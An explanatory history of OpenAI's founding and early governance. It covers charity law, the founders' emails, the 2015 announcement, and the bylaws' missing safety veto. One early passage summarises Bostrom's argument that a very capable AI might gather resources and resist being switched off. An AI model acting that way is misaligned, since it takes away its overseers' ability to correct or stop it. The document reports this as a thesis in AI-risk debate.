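# The founding and early governance of OpenAI: its mission, its promises on safety and openness, and whether they were kept

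## The field in 2015 and how US law treats a charity

OpenAI is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, best known for the chatbot ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022. Investors valued it at $852 billion in a March 2026 funding round. OpenAI started as a charity in December 2015. Its founders included the entrepreneur Elon Musk, the startup investor Sam Altman, the engineer Greg Brockman and the researcher Ilya Sutskever. They said it would develop AI to benefit humanity, without any need to make money. In 2019 the charity set up a for-profit company that it controlled and that could take investors' money. In 2025 that company became a corporation with ordinary shares, and the charity received about a quarter of them.

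OpenAI's directors and former employees, law professors, two state attorneys general and a federal jury have all considered whether it kept its founding promises. Much of the argument is about which of those promises anyone could enforce. That depends on US charity law, which works quite differently from company law. The promises are also hard to understand without knowing roughly where AI stood in 2014 and 2015.

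### Deep learning, DeepMind and the fear of a single winner

In 2012 Sutskever, then a student at the University of Toronto, entered an image-recognition contest called ImageNet with Alex Krizhevsky and their supervisor, Geoffrey Hinton. Their entry was a neural network, a program made of many simple units whose connections strengthen or weaken as it works through examples. Stacking such units in many layers is called deep learning. The program could offer five labels for each photograph, and it missed the right one about 15% of the time, compared with about 26% for the runner-up. Neural networks were decades old by then, but the Toronto group had far more labelled pictures than earlier researchers, and graphics chips fast enough to train on them. Large technology companies soon began hiring the academics who knew how to do this.

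In January 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a London startup that said it aimed to build a general intelligence. In February 2015 DeepMind's researchers published a program that learned to play 49 Atari video games using only the pixels on the screen and the score. On 29 of them it achieved more than three-quarters of a professional tester's score. The games were simple, but people took notice because the same learning method handled all of them without being given the rules of any game.

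DeepMind was trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI later defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about what might happen if machines became far more capable than that. He argued that a very capable system need not have goals that humans would endorse, and that almost any goal would give it reason to gather resources and resist being switched off. If such a system could improve itself, the first project to build one might get so far ahead that nobody could restrain it.

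That argument raises two separate worries, that nobody will control the machine and that a machine which obeys its owner perfectly will give that owner enormous power. Bostrom answered the second with a "common good principle", under which people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity. Musk recommended the book on Twitter in August 2014 and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In January 2015 he gave $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. Many researchers thought these worries were premature, including Andrew Ng, who had helped start Google's deep learning group and compared them to fears of overpopulation on Mars.

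OpenAI's founders had both worries about Google. *Not for Private Gain*, an open letter by Hedley, Gandhi and colleagues (2025), says the founders saw DeepMind as the leader in AI and the only major company openly trying to build AGI, and believed that a business answerable to shareholders must not get there first. The letter's signatories, who include former OpenAI employees, were campaigning against the company's restructuring, and their main evidence on this point is one private email that Altman sent in May 2015. Still, OpenAI's launch announcement fits their account, since it presented freedom from financial obligations as the new laboratory's advantage. The founders meant to compete with Google to build the technology, but they chose a legal form that would make them answer to somebody other than shareholders.

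### What makes a charity different from a company

Shareholders own a company, elect its directors, and can expect a share of any profits. A nonprofit corporation typically has no shareholders. State law generally bars it from distributing assets to the people who control it, as the Congressional Research Service's *Frequently Asked Questions About Tax-Exempt Organizations* (2026) explains, and requires it to spend those assets on its purpose.

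An organization becomes a nonprofit under state law and must qualify separately for exemption from federal income tax. The most common route to exemption is section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, which covers organizations that exist for religious, charitable, scientific, educational and a few other purposes. Donors to a 501(c)(3) charity can also deduct their gifts from their taxable income. OpenAI incorporated as a nonprofit in Delaware and obtained 501(c)(3) status.

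The charity's purpose is stated in its certificate of incorporation, the document that creates the corporation. Directors can amend the certificate. But *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, by the nonprofit law scholars Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz (2024), points out that a board wishing to change a charity's purposes or dissolve it must follow the bylaws and state law, which typically means notifying regulators. Whatever the board decides, the assets the charity already has must stay in charitable use.

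Tax law adds two bans on private gain, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Prohibitions on Private Inurement & Benefit by Tax-Exempt Organizations* (2026). "Private inurement" means earnings or assets flowing to insiders, such as directors, officers or anyone else with real influence. The statute prohibits any amount. "Private benefit" can go to anyone, insider or not, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) tolerates it if it is incidental to the public good the charity does. A society for the study of history and immigration would break the private benefit rule if it researched only one family's ancestors and admitted only that family.

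The IRS can revoke a charity's exemption for either offence. It can also impose a milder penalty, a tax on the individuals involved. An insider who takes more from a public charity than they give in return owes 25% of the excess, and a further 200% if they do not put it right in time. A manager who knowingly went along with the deal owes 10% of the excess, up to $20,000 per transaction, which would probably do little to deter a technology executive.

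A charity can still pay well, as long as the pay is reasonable. But a nonprofit has no shares, so it cannot offer employees a stake in itself. This put a nonprofit laboratory at a real disadvantage when recruiting against companies that paid researchers partly in stock.

The leading Delaware case on what duties a charity's directors owe, and to whom, is *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991). Fred Kirby controlled a foundation that his family had endowed, and he replaced his siblings on its board with his wife and children. The Delaware Supreme Court allowed this, holding that he owed a duty only to the foundation, not to his siblings. But it also held that people who run a charity with a limited purpose owe a "special duty" to advance that purpose and protect the charity's assets. Any action that plainly endangers the purpose or the assets is beyond the corporation's powers.

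The rest of the opinion is less strict. Judges will not second-guess the wisdom of a decision that looks valid on its face. A deal in which directors have a personal interest can stand if independent directors approve it or a court finds it fair. Delaware's attorney general had asked for the tougher rules that govern trustees, which forbid almost all self-dealing. The court refused, reasoning that a founder who sets up a corporation instead of a trust has chosen the more flexible rules that go with it. OpenAI's founders also set it up as a Delaware corporation.

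### Who can take a charity to court

The named beneficiaries of a private trust can complain if the trustee cheats them, but a charity serves the public, or humanity, so no particular person has a claim. Centuries ago, English law began letting the Crown's lawyer sue on the public's behalf, and American states gave that job to their attorneys general. According to a draft restatement of the current rules, printed in part in the American Law Institute's publication The ALI Adviser, the attorney general may investigate a charity of any legal form, demand documents, call witnesses and ask a court for relief. An attorney general may not override the directors' judgment on matters within their discretion, and must persuade a judge to get an order. Two attorneys general have this role for OpenAI, one in Delaware, where it is incorporated, and one in California, where it keeps its assets.

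Donors, by contrast, usually cannot sue. *Does Elon Musk's Lawsuit Against OpenAI Have Merit* (Brakman Reiser, 2024) explains that donors who make a gift give up both their ownership of it and their right to go to court over it. Normally, only the charity's other directors and the attorney general can challenge how its leaders behave. A donor can write a right to sue into the gift agreement, but that right covers only how the gift is used, not whether the charity is faithful to its mission in general.

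Members of the public are in an even weaker position, as donors and students found when they sued Yale University. In the ruling, which CALI's *Supervision/Enforcement of Charitable Trusts* reprints, the Connecticut court required a specific, personal and legal interest, not just the concern that any member of the community might feel.

There are decent reasons to limit who can sue a charity. Charities often pursue divisive causes, and if anyone could sue, opponents would overwhelm them with lawsuits. Competitors could use the courts to take a charity's valuable assets. Sensible people would decline to serve on boards. Brakman Reiser makes all these points but still thinks the limits leave a gap, because enforcement then depends on an official with a small budget who may be reluctant to take on several billionaires at once.

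Delaware's own attorney general had made much the same complaint in *Oberly*, arguing that it was unfair to leave the public relying on "the inclination and budget of a public official". The court answered that the law unambiguously put the burden on the attorney general, and added that an attorney general who fails to challenge a self-interested deal in effect ratifies it for the public. The attorneys general of Delaware and California did involve themselves in OpenAI's affairs, and in 2025 they set conditions on its restructuring.

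### When a charity owns a business

A charity may own a for-profit company, and many do. How much it may own depends on its tax category. The IRS presumes that a 501(c)(3) organization is a private foundation unless it shows that it qualifies as a public charity, generally through broad public support or activity. A private foundation is the sort of body that one rich family funds and controls. Unlike public charities, private foundations pay penalty taxes on "excess business holdings", broadly anything above a fifth of a company's voting stock, counting what insiders own.

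OpenAI's nonprofit is a public charity, even though it has called itself the OpenAI Foundation since 2025. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* notes that this status also exempts it from the rule that private foundations must pay out 5% a year. The article mentions the usual European comparison, Denmark's Novo Nordisk Foundation, which controls a drug company. Critics object that the Danish foundation has a fully independent board, while nearly the same people sit on the boards of OpenAI's charity and its company.

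A charity's directors still have a duty to its purpose when the charity owns a company. They are supposed to use their control of the company to serve that purpose, even when doing so costs the business money. OpenAI's 2019 arrangement relied on this duty, and investors agreed in writing that the mission came first. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz warn that even the most careful structure achieves nothing if the board members don't do their job.

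Hedley and colleagues cite a 2002 Pennsylvania case about the trust that supports the Milton Hershey School, a school founded for orphans. The trust wanted to sell its controlling interest in the Hershey chocolate company. The state's attorney general sued to stop the sale and won, and the court doubted that even a premium price would make up for the loss of control. The case is suggestive for OpenAI but not binding, since it comes from another state and concerned a trust, which Delaware's court carefully distinguished from a charitable corporation. The argument against selling control is arguably stronger for OpenAI in one respect. OpenAI's purpose concerned how AGI turns out, and control over a leading AI developer bears directly on that, whereas the school's purpose had nothing to do with chocolate.

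### Three kinds of promise

OpenAI's founders made commitments in legal filings, in public and in private, and people who accuse the company of betrayal often run these together.

A charity's purpose is legally binding if it is written into the certificate of incorporation, and an attorney general can go to court over it. How much it requires depends on the wording, and OpenAI's 2015 wording was loose: the technology would benefit the public, and the corporation would seek to open-source it "when applicable". Anupam Chander, a Georgetown law professor who wrote alongside Brakman Reiser, did not find that particularly demanding. He added that a charity may sell services to pay for its work, and that not everything it does has to benefit the public.

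A public statement of intent is anything OpenAI told the world outside its legal documents, such as the announcement of December 2015 or the Charter, its statement of principles of April 2018. Breaking one may be dishonourable without being unlawful. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 17510.8*, however, a charity that accepts donations in the state creates a charitable trust and must use the money for the declared purposes for which it sought it. So a public statement might matter in court if OpenAI also used it to seek donations. This is in tension with *Oberly*, where the court treated a gift to a charitable corporation as an outright gift for its corporate purposes.

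The founders also had private understandings, which survive mostly in emails. *Oberly* involved similar evidence. The ousted siblings relied on a 1966 letter in which their father said he hoped later generations of the family would help manage the foundation. The court called the letter a legally insignificant expression of his hopes, since he could have had the certificate amended if he wanted a guarantee. But it also said the letter might have helped settle the meaning of an ambiguous certificate. The phrase "when applicable" in OpenAI's certificate is unclear, so the founders' emails may matter more than the father's letter did.

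A private understanding can also matter if a donor attached it to a gift. Musk made this argument when he sued. He said he had given $38 million on the terms that OpenAI would be open source and would remain a nonprofit. Geeta Kohli Tewari, a law professor whom Fortune (2025) interviewed, was sceptical, and compared a donor without a binding contract to a parent who wants to pick a grown child's career. In January 2026 the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, called the evidence unclear but let the claim go to trial, as Bloomberg Government reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*.

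The same promise could therefore bind OpenAI in one year and not in another, depending on which entity made it and that entity's legal form. The latest form, the public benefit corporation (PBC), is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit along with shareholders' interests. Only shareholders can sue over how the directors balance the two.

| Date | Legal form |
|---|---|
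| December 2015 | OpenAI, Inc., a Delaware nonprofit corporation and 501(c)(3) charity with no owners |
| March 2019 | The charity, plus a for-profit partnership under its control that capped investors' returns |
| October 2025 | OpenAI Group PBC, with the charity, now the OpenAI Foundation, holding about 26% and appointing its directors |

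## Planning and announcing OpenAI in 2015

On 25 May 2015, Altman emailed Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had decided "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Altman was running Y Combinator (YC), a firm that takes small stakes in batches of new startups, and he asked whether YC should start a "Manhattan Project for AI". He suggested that the technology would belong to the world through some sort of nonprofit, and the researchers would get "startup-like compensation if it works". Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation.

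Even if nobody could stop AI, a second well-funded laboratory might make things worse by giving Google a reason to hurry. Altman did not raise that possibility.

Musk told the founding story differently at the 2026 trial. He testified that OpenAI existed essentially because of a discussion with Google co-founder Larry Page, who had called him a "specieist" for caring more about humanity's survival than AI's. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also reported his view that Google had all the money, computers and talent at the time. Musk was a plaintiff describing events from over a decade earlier, but he also expressed his fear of Google in writing in 2015 and 2016.

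Most of these emails are public only because Musk sued. The Decoder reported that his lawyers cited one from the summer of 2015 as evidence, OpenAI published others in 2024 to answer him, and more came out as exhibits at the trial. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* arranges many of them by date. The emails are an incomplete record because both sides had a case to win when they chose what to release, and the founders also settled things by phone.

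### Who would decide what was safe

On 24 June Altman sent Musk a detailed plan. The laboratory would try to create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", because he thought the safest future was one in which many people had the technology. Safety should be "a first-class requirement". He wanted to start with seven to ten people in a spare YC building in Mountain View. A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. When it wasn't obvious what that meant, five people would decide: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Musk replied, "Agree on all."

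Altman had changed his mind about pay since May. He now wanted the researchers' financial upside to be "uncorrelated to what they build", and proposed a competitive salary plus YC shares. He thought this would remove some of the conflict of interest. Someone who will get rich if a system is released is badly placed to judge whether it is too dangerous to release. He also suggested that whoever ran the team should probably stay off the governing group.

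The governing group was the weak point because Altman did not explain how its five members would settle a disagreement or how anyone could remove them.

By October Altman had a more specific idea, a "Safety Board" that would act as a "second key" for releasing anything that could be dangerous. He proposed it in an email described in *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*, Hayden Field's running list of the trial exhibits for The Verge. He and Musk would be the board's first two members, with perhaps three more to follow within a year. Musk replied that governance was critical, because he did not want to fund something that went in the wrong direction.

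On 20 November Altman told Musk that "YC AI" would be a Delaware nonprofit with Musk, Altman and Sutskever on its board, and that the board planned to elect two outsiders. The proposed bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that "potentially compromises the safety of humanity", and the researchers' employment contracts would refer to this rule.

This rule would have given the board a real veto, and it was much more specific than the founders' other safety language in 2015. But it covered only releasing a technology, not building one, and Altman did not say who would decide whether a system was dangerous enough to need a vote. Sutskever, who became research director, would also have voted on his own team's work, although in June Altman had wanted to keep the head of the team off the governing group. Musk's reply did not mention the safety rule. Whether it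 became binding depends on the bylaws the founders adopted.

### Musk's two suggestions about the structure

Musk did object to the legal structure on 20 November. He wanted the laboratory to be independent of YC, and he thought paying people a nonprofit salary plus YC stock "muddies the alignment of incentives". He wrote that it would probably be better to have "a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit". A C corp is an ordinary American company with shareholders.

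OpenAI has emphasized that sentence. In *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, OpenAI (2024) published the exchange under a heading stating that OpenAI started as a nonprofit "which Elon questioned". PBS reported that OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt asked Musk at the trial about his 2015 emails on making OpenAI a standard company.

But in another November email, according to Field, Musk praised a "great call" with Brockman and suggested a nonprofit, an "independent, pure play 501c3" with a clear focus on distributing strong AI widely to humanity. The laboratory would still aim to earn more than it spent at some point, and would put the surplus into its reserves. Musk probably wrote this on 22 November or soon after, since Brockman emailed him that day to follow up on a phone call. OpenAI's 2024 post does not include this email in its entry for November 2015.

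Musk suggested a for-profit company and then, apparently within days, proposed a charity. The first email is fair evidence that he had no fixed objection to a company in late 2015, but weak evidence that he wanted one, because his complaint was mostly about how to pay the staff. The later email supports his side more, although it contains no promise that the charity would never change.

He also suggested the name "Freemind", to contrast with DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". Altman suggested "Axon", or something related to Alan Turing. Musk was open to a Turing name but wanted to avoid referring to the Turing test, which he thought sounded too much like replacing humans.

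### Where the billion dollars came from

Brockman's email of 22 November linked to a draft of the launch announcement. He hoped OpenAI would enter the field as a neutral group and shift the conversation towards "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company". Musk liked the draft but wrote that they needed a much bigger funding figure than $100 million "to avoid sounding hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending". He suggested announcing a $1 billion funding commitment and added: "This is real. I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide."

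The $1 billion figure was therefore partly a recruiting device. OpenAI went on to announce a founding staff of nine. Even at the higher salary of $275,000 that it soon paid them, they would have cost roughly $2.5 million a year, so the laboratory did not need $1 billion to open. Computers would cost more, but nobody in these emails presented a budget of $1 billion.

OpenAI and Musk later disputed what this commitment amounted to. In *OpenAI and Elon Musk*, OpenAI (2024) presented it as Musk's idea, and replaced "This is real" with an ellipsis when quoting him in the main text. It also reported receiving less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from others. In its counterclaims against Musk, OpenAI (2025) said he had pledged $1 billion in donations, a slightly generous reading of an email in which he offered to make up the difference. The announcement attributed the commitment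 to all the funders together and gave no individual amounts.

### Hiring against DeepMind

On 8 December Musk told Altman that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent". In his draft of the opening, Musk warned that the pay was "low compared to what others will offer", and Altman kept the phrase in his own version. The published text omitted it and warned only that the work was difficult.

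By then the founders were worried about losing people before they had started. On 11 December, the day of the launch, Altman told Musk he had just heard that DeepMind would make "massive counteroffers" to everyone at OpenAI the next day. He said that DeepMind's people had been cornering recruits at NIPS, the field's main annual conference. This was a second-hand account of a rival, and Altman was using it to ask for money to raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Musk asked whether Sutskever had given "a solid yes". Altman replied that Sutskever had just given his word, and a few minutes later added that the news would go out at 1:30 that afternoon.

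In February 2016 Brockman told Musk how the founding team had been paid. Their first offers were $175,000 a year. The day after the launch, OpenAI raised everyone's pay by $100,000 and asked each person to promise to ignore all counteroffers. They also received a small amount of YC stock, which they could swap for a $125,000 annual bonus or the equivalent in YC or SpaceX shares. Later recruits got $175,000 plus a bonus of about $125,000 that depended on a performance review.

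Brockman also listed what some researchers had been earning or could earn elsewhere. The table adds the figure Sutskever gave in his 2026 testimony, which ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026) and WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster* reported.

| Researcher | Pay or offer elsewhere, per year |
|---|---|
| John Schulman | $250,000 in total from DeepMind; he thought he could get $300,000 |
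| Wojciech Zaremba | About $1.25 million from Facebook, as a verbal offer |
| Andrew Tulloch, a candidate in February 2016 | $800,000 at Facebook, much of it in stock |
| Ian Goodfellow, a candidate in February 2016 | $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock at Google |
| Ilya Sutskever | $6 million from Google |

The sacrifice was very uneven. Schulman's salary at OpenAI was higher than DeepMind's offer, while Zaremba gave up something like a million dollars a year and Sutskever several times that. It does suggest that at least some of the founding staff took the stated mission seriously, since they could have made far more money elsewhere. (Sutskever did very well in the end. WIRED put his stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion.)

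The pay scheme kept to Altman's principle from June, because none of the stock depended on what the researchers built. But the staff of a charity could end up holding shares in businesses that its two co-chairs ran, Altman's YC and Musk's SpaceX, which was a different problem. Musk complained on 20 November that YC stock muddied people's incentives, and two days later he suggested adding SpaceX stock as an option.

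In private, the group that Brockman's draft described as neutral and collaborative was trying very hard to beat DeepMind. On launch day, Musk had told the new team that they were outmanned and outgunned "by a ridiculous margin". When Brockman later asked whether to hold salaries steady, Musk told him to raise them. He wrote that OpenAI would "get whipped by Deepmind" unless it hired the best people in the world, and that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress".

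### What the announcement promised

Brockman and Sutskever signed the announcement, *Introducing OpenAI*, on behalf of the team. Ariel Conn (2015) reproduced it the same day in *OpenAI Announced* for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of powerful technologies.

They described OpenAI as a nonprofit research company that would advance digital intelligence in whatever way would probably do all of humanity the most good, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Most of that sentence comes from Musk's draft of 8 December, though he had written "unencumbered by an obligation to generate financial returns". The change matters a little because a charity has no obligation to make money for owners, but whether it needs to make money depends on donors continuing to give. By early 2017 the founders had concluded that they would need billions of dollars.

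The people and funders were as follows:

- **Co-chairs:** Altman and Musk.
- **Staff:** Sutskever as research director, Brockman as chief technology officer, and Trevor Blackwell, Vicki Cheung, Andrej Karpathy, Durk Kingma, John Schulman, Pamela Vagata and Wojciech Zaremba.
- **Advisers:** Pieter Abbeel, Yoshua Bengio, Alan Kay, Sergey Levine and Vishal Sikka.
- **Funders:** Altman, Brockman, Musk, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, Jessica Livingston of YC, the investor Peter Thiel, Amazon Web Services, the Indian technology company Infosys, and YC's research arm.

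Gates, Omidyar and Moskovitz, who would have filled three of the five governing seats in Altman's June plan, do not appear in the announcement. OpenAI said its funders had "committed" $1 billion in total and that it expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of this in the next few years.

OpenAI made few firm promises in the announcement about how it would behave. It said it would share any patents with the world and freely collaborate with other institutions. Researchers would be "strongly encouraged" to publish their work as "papers, blog posts, or code", which left OpenAI free to withhold some of it. The phrase "open source" does not appear in the announcement. This fits Altman's June email, in which he expected an "ongoing conversation" about what to open-source and what not to. Three weeks after the launch, Sutskever told the other founders by email that OpenAI should become less open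 as it got closer to building AI.

Much of the rest of the announcement expressed hopes rather than commitments. OpenAI was "hoping to grow" into an institution that could put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interest, and its "aim" as a nonprofit was to build value for everyone rather than shareholders. It did not say that it would always be a nonprofit. It also expected to work with companies to "research and deploy new technologies", which suggests that the founders had not ruled out commerce.

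The best way to make the announcement's statements legally binding would be to use California's rule on what charities say when they seek donations. But OpenAI only told readers that rich people had already committed money; it did not ask readers to donate.

The launch notice also contained almost nothing about how OpenAI would make AI safe. Brockman and Sutskever wrote that human-level AI could do enormous damage if people built or used it incorrectly. But they named no safety research, tests a system would have to pass, or body that could block a release. They also did not mention regulation, which Altman had promised in May to "aggressively support". The notice was short, and few technical methods for making advanced AI safe existed in 2015. But a veto over dangerous releases, which Altman had described three weeks earlier, needed no technical breakthrough. A veto may have seemed out of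 place in a notice aimed at researchers who wanted to publish, though this is a guess.

### Two versions of one sentence

The announcement's nearest thing to a safety commitment was the word "safely", which has since been removed from the post on OpenAI's website. In the copy that Conn posted, the founders wrote that AI should be an extension of individual human wills and "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". *Introducing OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2015), as displayed on OpenAI's site in June 2026, has "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". Neither text contains any other form of the word "safe".

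| Version | Wording on distribution |
|---|---|
| Musk's draft, 8 December 2015 | "as broadly as possible" |
| Altman's draft, 8 December 2015 | "as broadly as possible" |
| Future of Life Institute's copy, 11 December 2015 | "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely" |
| OpenAI's site, June 2026 | "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible" |

The Future of Life Institute did not add "safely", because two other sites copied the same wording. Patrick Durusau (2015), in *Introducing OpenAI*, copied the announcement onto his blog at 11:55 that night. A third site reprinted the opening the next day, crediting Brockman and Sutskever (2015), in *OpenAI wants to ensure artificial intelligence becomes an "extension of individual human wills"*. So someone added the word between 8 and 11 December, and someone removed it after these copies were made.

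It is difficult to say when the wording changed, because the dated copies only place the change between 12 December 2015 and June 2026. Futurism's *Elon Musk Helps Launch OpenAI, Non-Profit Dedicated to Artificial Intelligence* has "as possible", which might point to an early edit. But that article is undated and mostly paraphrase, and its writer could have tidied up a clumsy phrase.

An editor at OpenAI could have done the same. Somebody also reworked the page on OpenAI's site in ways that had nothing to do with safety, since the opening paragraphs break in different places from those in the 2015 copies, the Twitter handle is new and the contact address is gone. In June 2016, *OpenAI technical goals* (OpenAI, 2016) used the shorter phrase in the same sentence as safety, giving the mission as building safe AI and ensuring that its benefits were "as widely and evenly distributed as possible".

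The edit changes the meaning, though perhaps not in OpenAI's favour. In the original, safety limits how widely OpenAI should distribute AI, which would justify withholding a dangerous system. Without the adverb, the sentence reads as a stronger commitment to sharing, which makes OpenAI's later secrecy look worse. This is a problem for the argument that OpenAI removed the word out of self-interest.

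This is separate from a better-known change to the mission statement in OpenAI's annual tax filings, which Fortune (2026) compared year by year. The 2016 and 2017 versions included helping the world "build safe AI technology". The scholar Alnoor Ebrahim told the magazine that neither the foundation's mission nor the company's now explicitly refers to safety. He thought this would make it hard to hold their boards accountable for safety.

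### How the press reported the launch

Musk had predicted on 8 December that the press would mostly quote the opening lines, and he was right. Reporters also made the promises sound firmer than they were. In the Fortune article *Elon Musk, Amazon Create Artificial Intelligence Research Center* (2015), Stacey Higginbotham wrote of the "$1 billion donated", although the funders had only committed it, and said that OpenAI would make any advances publicly available. The Next Web reported that the laboratory had "nearly $1 billion in funding". The Kurzweil Library's *Musk, others commit $1 billion to non-profit AI research company* (2015) correctly described the money as committed, but its subheading was about "open-sourcing AI development" to prevent a takeover by an AI superpower.

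OpenAI had not quite said that it had a billion dollars or that it would give away everything it made, but readers could easily have believed both. Its name and the headline figure contributed to that impression, so OpenAI shares the blame with the reporters.

The coverage was mostly friendly. Durusau joked that with Musk involved he had expected the name "SkyNet II", after the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films, but he thought "OpenAI" was a good name given the planned transparency. Higginbotham was also glad to see such an organization, but she asked why nobody from outside the technology industry was taking part. She wanted it to include people from Washington and activists who believed biased software had already harmed their communities. She did not know about the June plan, in which Altman had proposed that five technology entrepreneurs decide what was good for the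 world.

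## The charity's legal documents, first board and money, 2015 to 2017

On 8 December 2015, the day Musk and Altman traded drafts of the launch announcement, Jonathan Levy filed a short certificate of incorporation for OpenAI, Inc. in Delaware. The directors adopted bylaws four weeks later. The charity attached both documents to the *Initial Registration Form* (2017) it sent to California's attorney general. On both openness and safety, the documents differ from what the founders told the public the week Levy filed the certificate.

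### The purpose in the certificate

Under Article Third, OpenAI's specific purpose was "to provide funding for research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence". The results were to benefit the public, and OpenAI was to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". It was not "organized for the private gain of any person".

Read literally, this wording describes a foundation that pays other people to do research, and the bylaws have an article on administering grants. OpenAI hired its own researchers. That was probably permissible, since Article Third also allowed any lawful activity that furthered the charity's purposes. But the mismatch suggests that nobody had tailored the wording very carefully to the laboratory Musk and Altman had in mind.

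The certificate, which an attorney general can enforce, contains the open-source clause but doesn't mention safety. The founders had mentioned safety only in the announcement, which nobody could easily enforce and which left out open source. This difference may have been an accident of drafting.

The certificate also has no equivalent of "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Its ban on private gain is narrower, since a charity may still earn money for its purpose.

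Article Fifth is much firmer. It "irrevocably" dedicates the corporation's property to the purposes in Article Third, and no part of the income or assets may ever benefit a director, an officer or any other private person. If OpenAI dissolves, whatever remains after its debts must go to another charity or to a government for public use. The *Petition to Attorney General re OpenAI* (2025), from a group of civic and nonprofit leaders, similarly argues that under California law everything such a charity owns is dedicated exclusively to charity. A charity can still sell an asset at a fair price, since the proceeds fall under the same restriction, but it cannot give the asset to investors or sell it to them for less than it is worth.

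### What changed in April 2020

OpenAI amended the certificate on 23 April 2020. Its purpose became "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", according to *Not for Private Gain*, and the words about private gain stayed. The new phrase came from OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which used it to state the mission. When it announced the for-profit partnership, OpenAI (2019) repeated the phrase and added "primarily by attempting to build safe AGI and share the benefits with the world". For the partnership's first year, the legal purpose of the charity controlling it did not mention AGI.

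A charity could have satisfied the 2015 purpose fairly easily by paying for useful AI research and releasing some of the code. The 2020 purpose is about how a technology turns out for everybody. No single organization can ensure that, so it is hard to say exactly when a board has failed.

Even so, the newer wording is more demanding in one way, because a director has to ask whether AGI is going well for humanity, including when somebody else is building it. *Not for Private Gain* relies heavily on this. Its signatories argue that building AGI is only a means to OpenAI's purpose, and they quote Brockman saying in 2019 that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". Their case would have been weaker under the 2015 wording. The newer wording is less demanding on open source, which it does not mention.

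Article Fifth tied OpenAI's property to the purposes in Article Third, but it did not specify whether gifts made before the amendment stayed tied to the article's earlier wording. *Not for Private Gain* cites a 1977 California case, *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger*, in which the court asked whether a new use of charitable assets was consistent with the charity's purpose, not whether it was desirable. Someone could argue from this case that the early donations are still bound by the open-source aim, but the words "seek to" and "when applicable" would make that argument hard to win.

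OpenAI's broad aim has stayed much the same since 2015, and Altman wrote about building a general AI in June of that year. OpenAI describes its history as one continuous mission. In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) traced the charity to "a conversation around a kitchen table" about developing AGI for humanity instead of private profit. A month earlier, its lawyers had told a court that it had had "one mission" since December 2015, that AGI should benefit all humanity. That wording is in neither the 2015 certificate nor the announcement.

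### A board that elects itself

OpenAI had no shareholders, and its bylaws of 4 January 2016 made the directors its only members, so they elected one another every year. Some nonprofits instead let a wider membership elect the board. Under Article Seventh of OpenAI's certificate there were no members at all, but this makes little practical difference. The board could have between one and seven directors, and they could remove any colleague "with or without cause". Only the directors could amend the bylaws, and they also voted on dissolving the charity, selling all its assets or changing its certificate.

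Directors could be removed very quickly. When they acted as a board, they needed at least 48 hours' notice for a meeting, or everybody's written consent to act without one. When they acted as members, they could act without a meeting or notice if enough of them signed to win a vote. On a board of three, two directors could have removed the third by signing a document.

No donor, employee or public official had a right to fill a board seat or block an appointment. Altman had told Musk in November 2015 that they would state a plan to elect two outsiders, but the bylaws did not require any outside directors. A contract between OpenAI and one of its directors could be valid if the disinterested directors approved it with full knowledge, or if it was fair to OpenAI. This resembles the flexible test that Delaware's court applied in *Oberly*.

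Self-electing boards are common among American charities. Nobody can buy control of one, but a board that starts out too small or too friendly can stay that way. The attorneys general and the IRS could step in, though normally only after something had gone wrong.

The bylaws are also relevant to Musk's later claim that he gave money on conditions. They gave OpenAI "complete control and discretion" over every contribution unless the board decided otherwise in a particular case. The directors approved the bylaws unanimously, so Musk agreed to this clause if he was already on the board. But the clause does not settle the matter against him, because the bylaws also allow for the possibility that some funds may be subject to a charitable trust.

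### The safety rule is not there

Altman had told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. Neither the bylaws nor the certificate contains such a rule or the word "safety". The bylaws use the word "technology" only once, in a provision on how to notify directors of meetings.

The founders could have put the rule somewhere else, such as the researchers' employment contracts, where Altman had wanted to refer to it. But in about 2017, OpenAI wrote on its website's mission page that "in the long term" it expected "to create formal processes for keeping technologies private when there are safety concerns". If the board already had to approve dangerous releases, OpenAI would probably have mentioned it there.

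The directors could still have stopped a release, because the bylaws put everything the corporation did under their ultimate direction. But they would have had to hear about it and intervene, whereas Altman's proposal would have required the staff to come to them first. A majority of the directors could have removed even that protection at any time by rewriting the bylaws.

### The first directors

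The 2017 registration form lists three directors: Musk, Altman and Christopher Clark, who was also president. Levy was secretary and treasurer. Sutskever, whom Altman had named in November 2015 as one of the first three directors, is not on the list. The tax filings collected on ProPublica's *Openai Inc* page show the same group for 2016.

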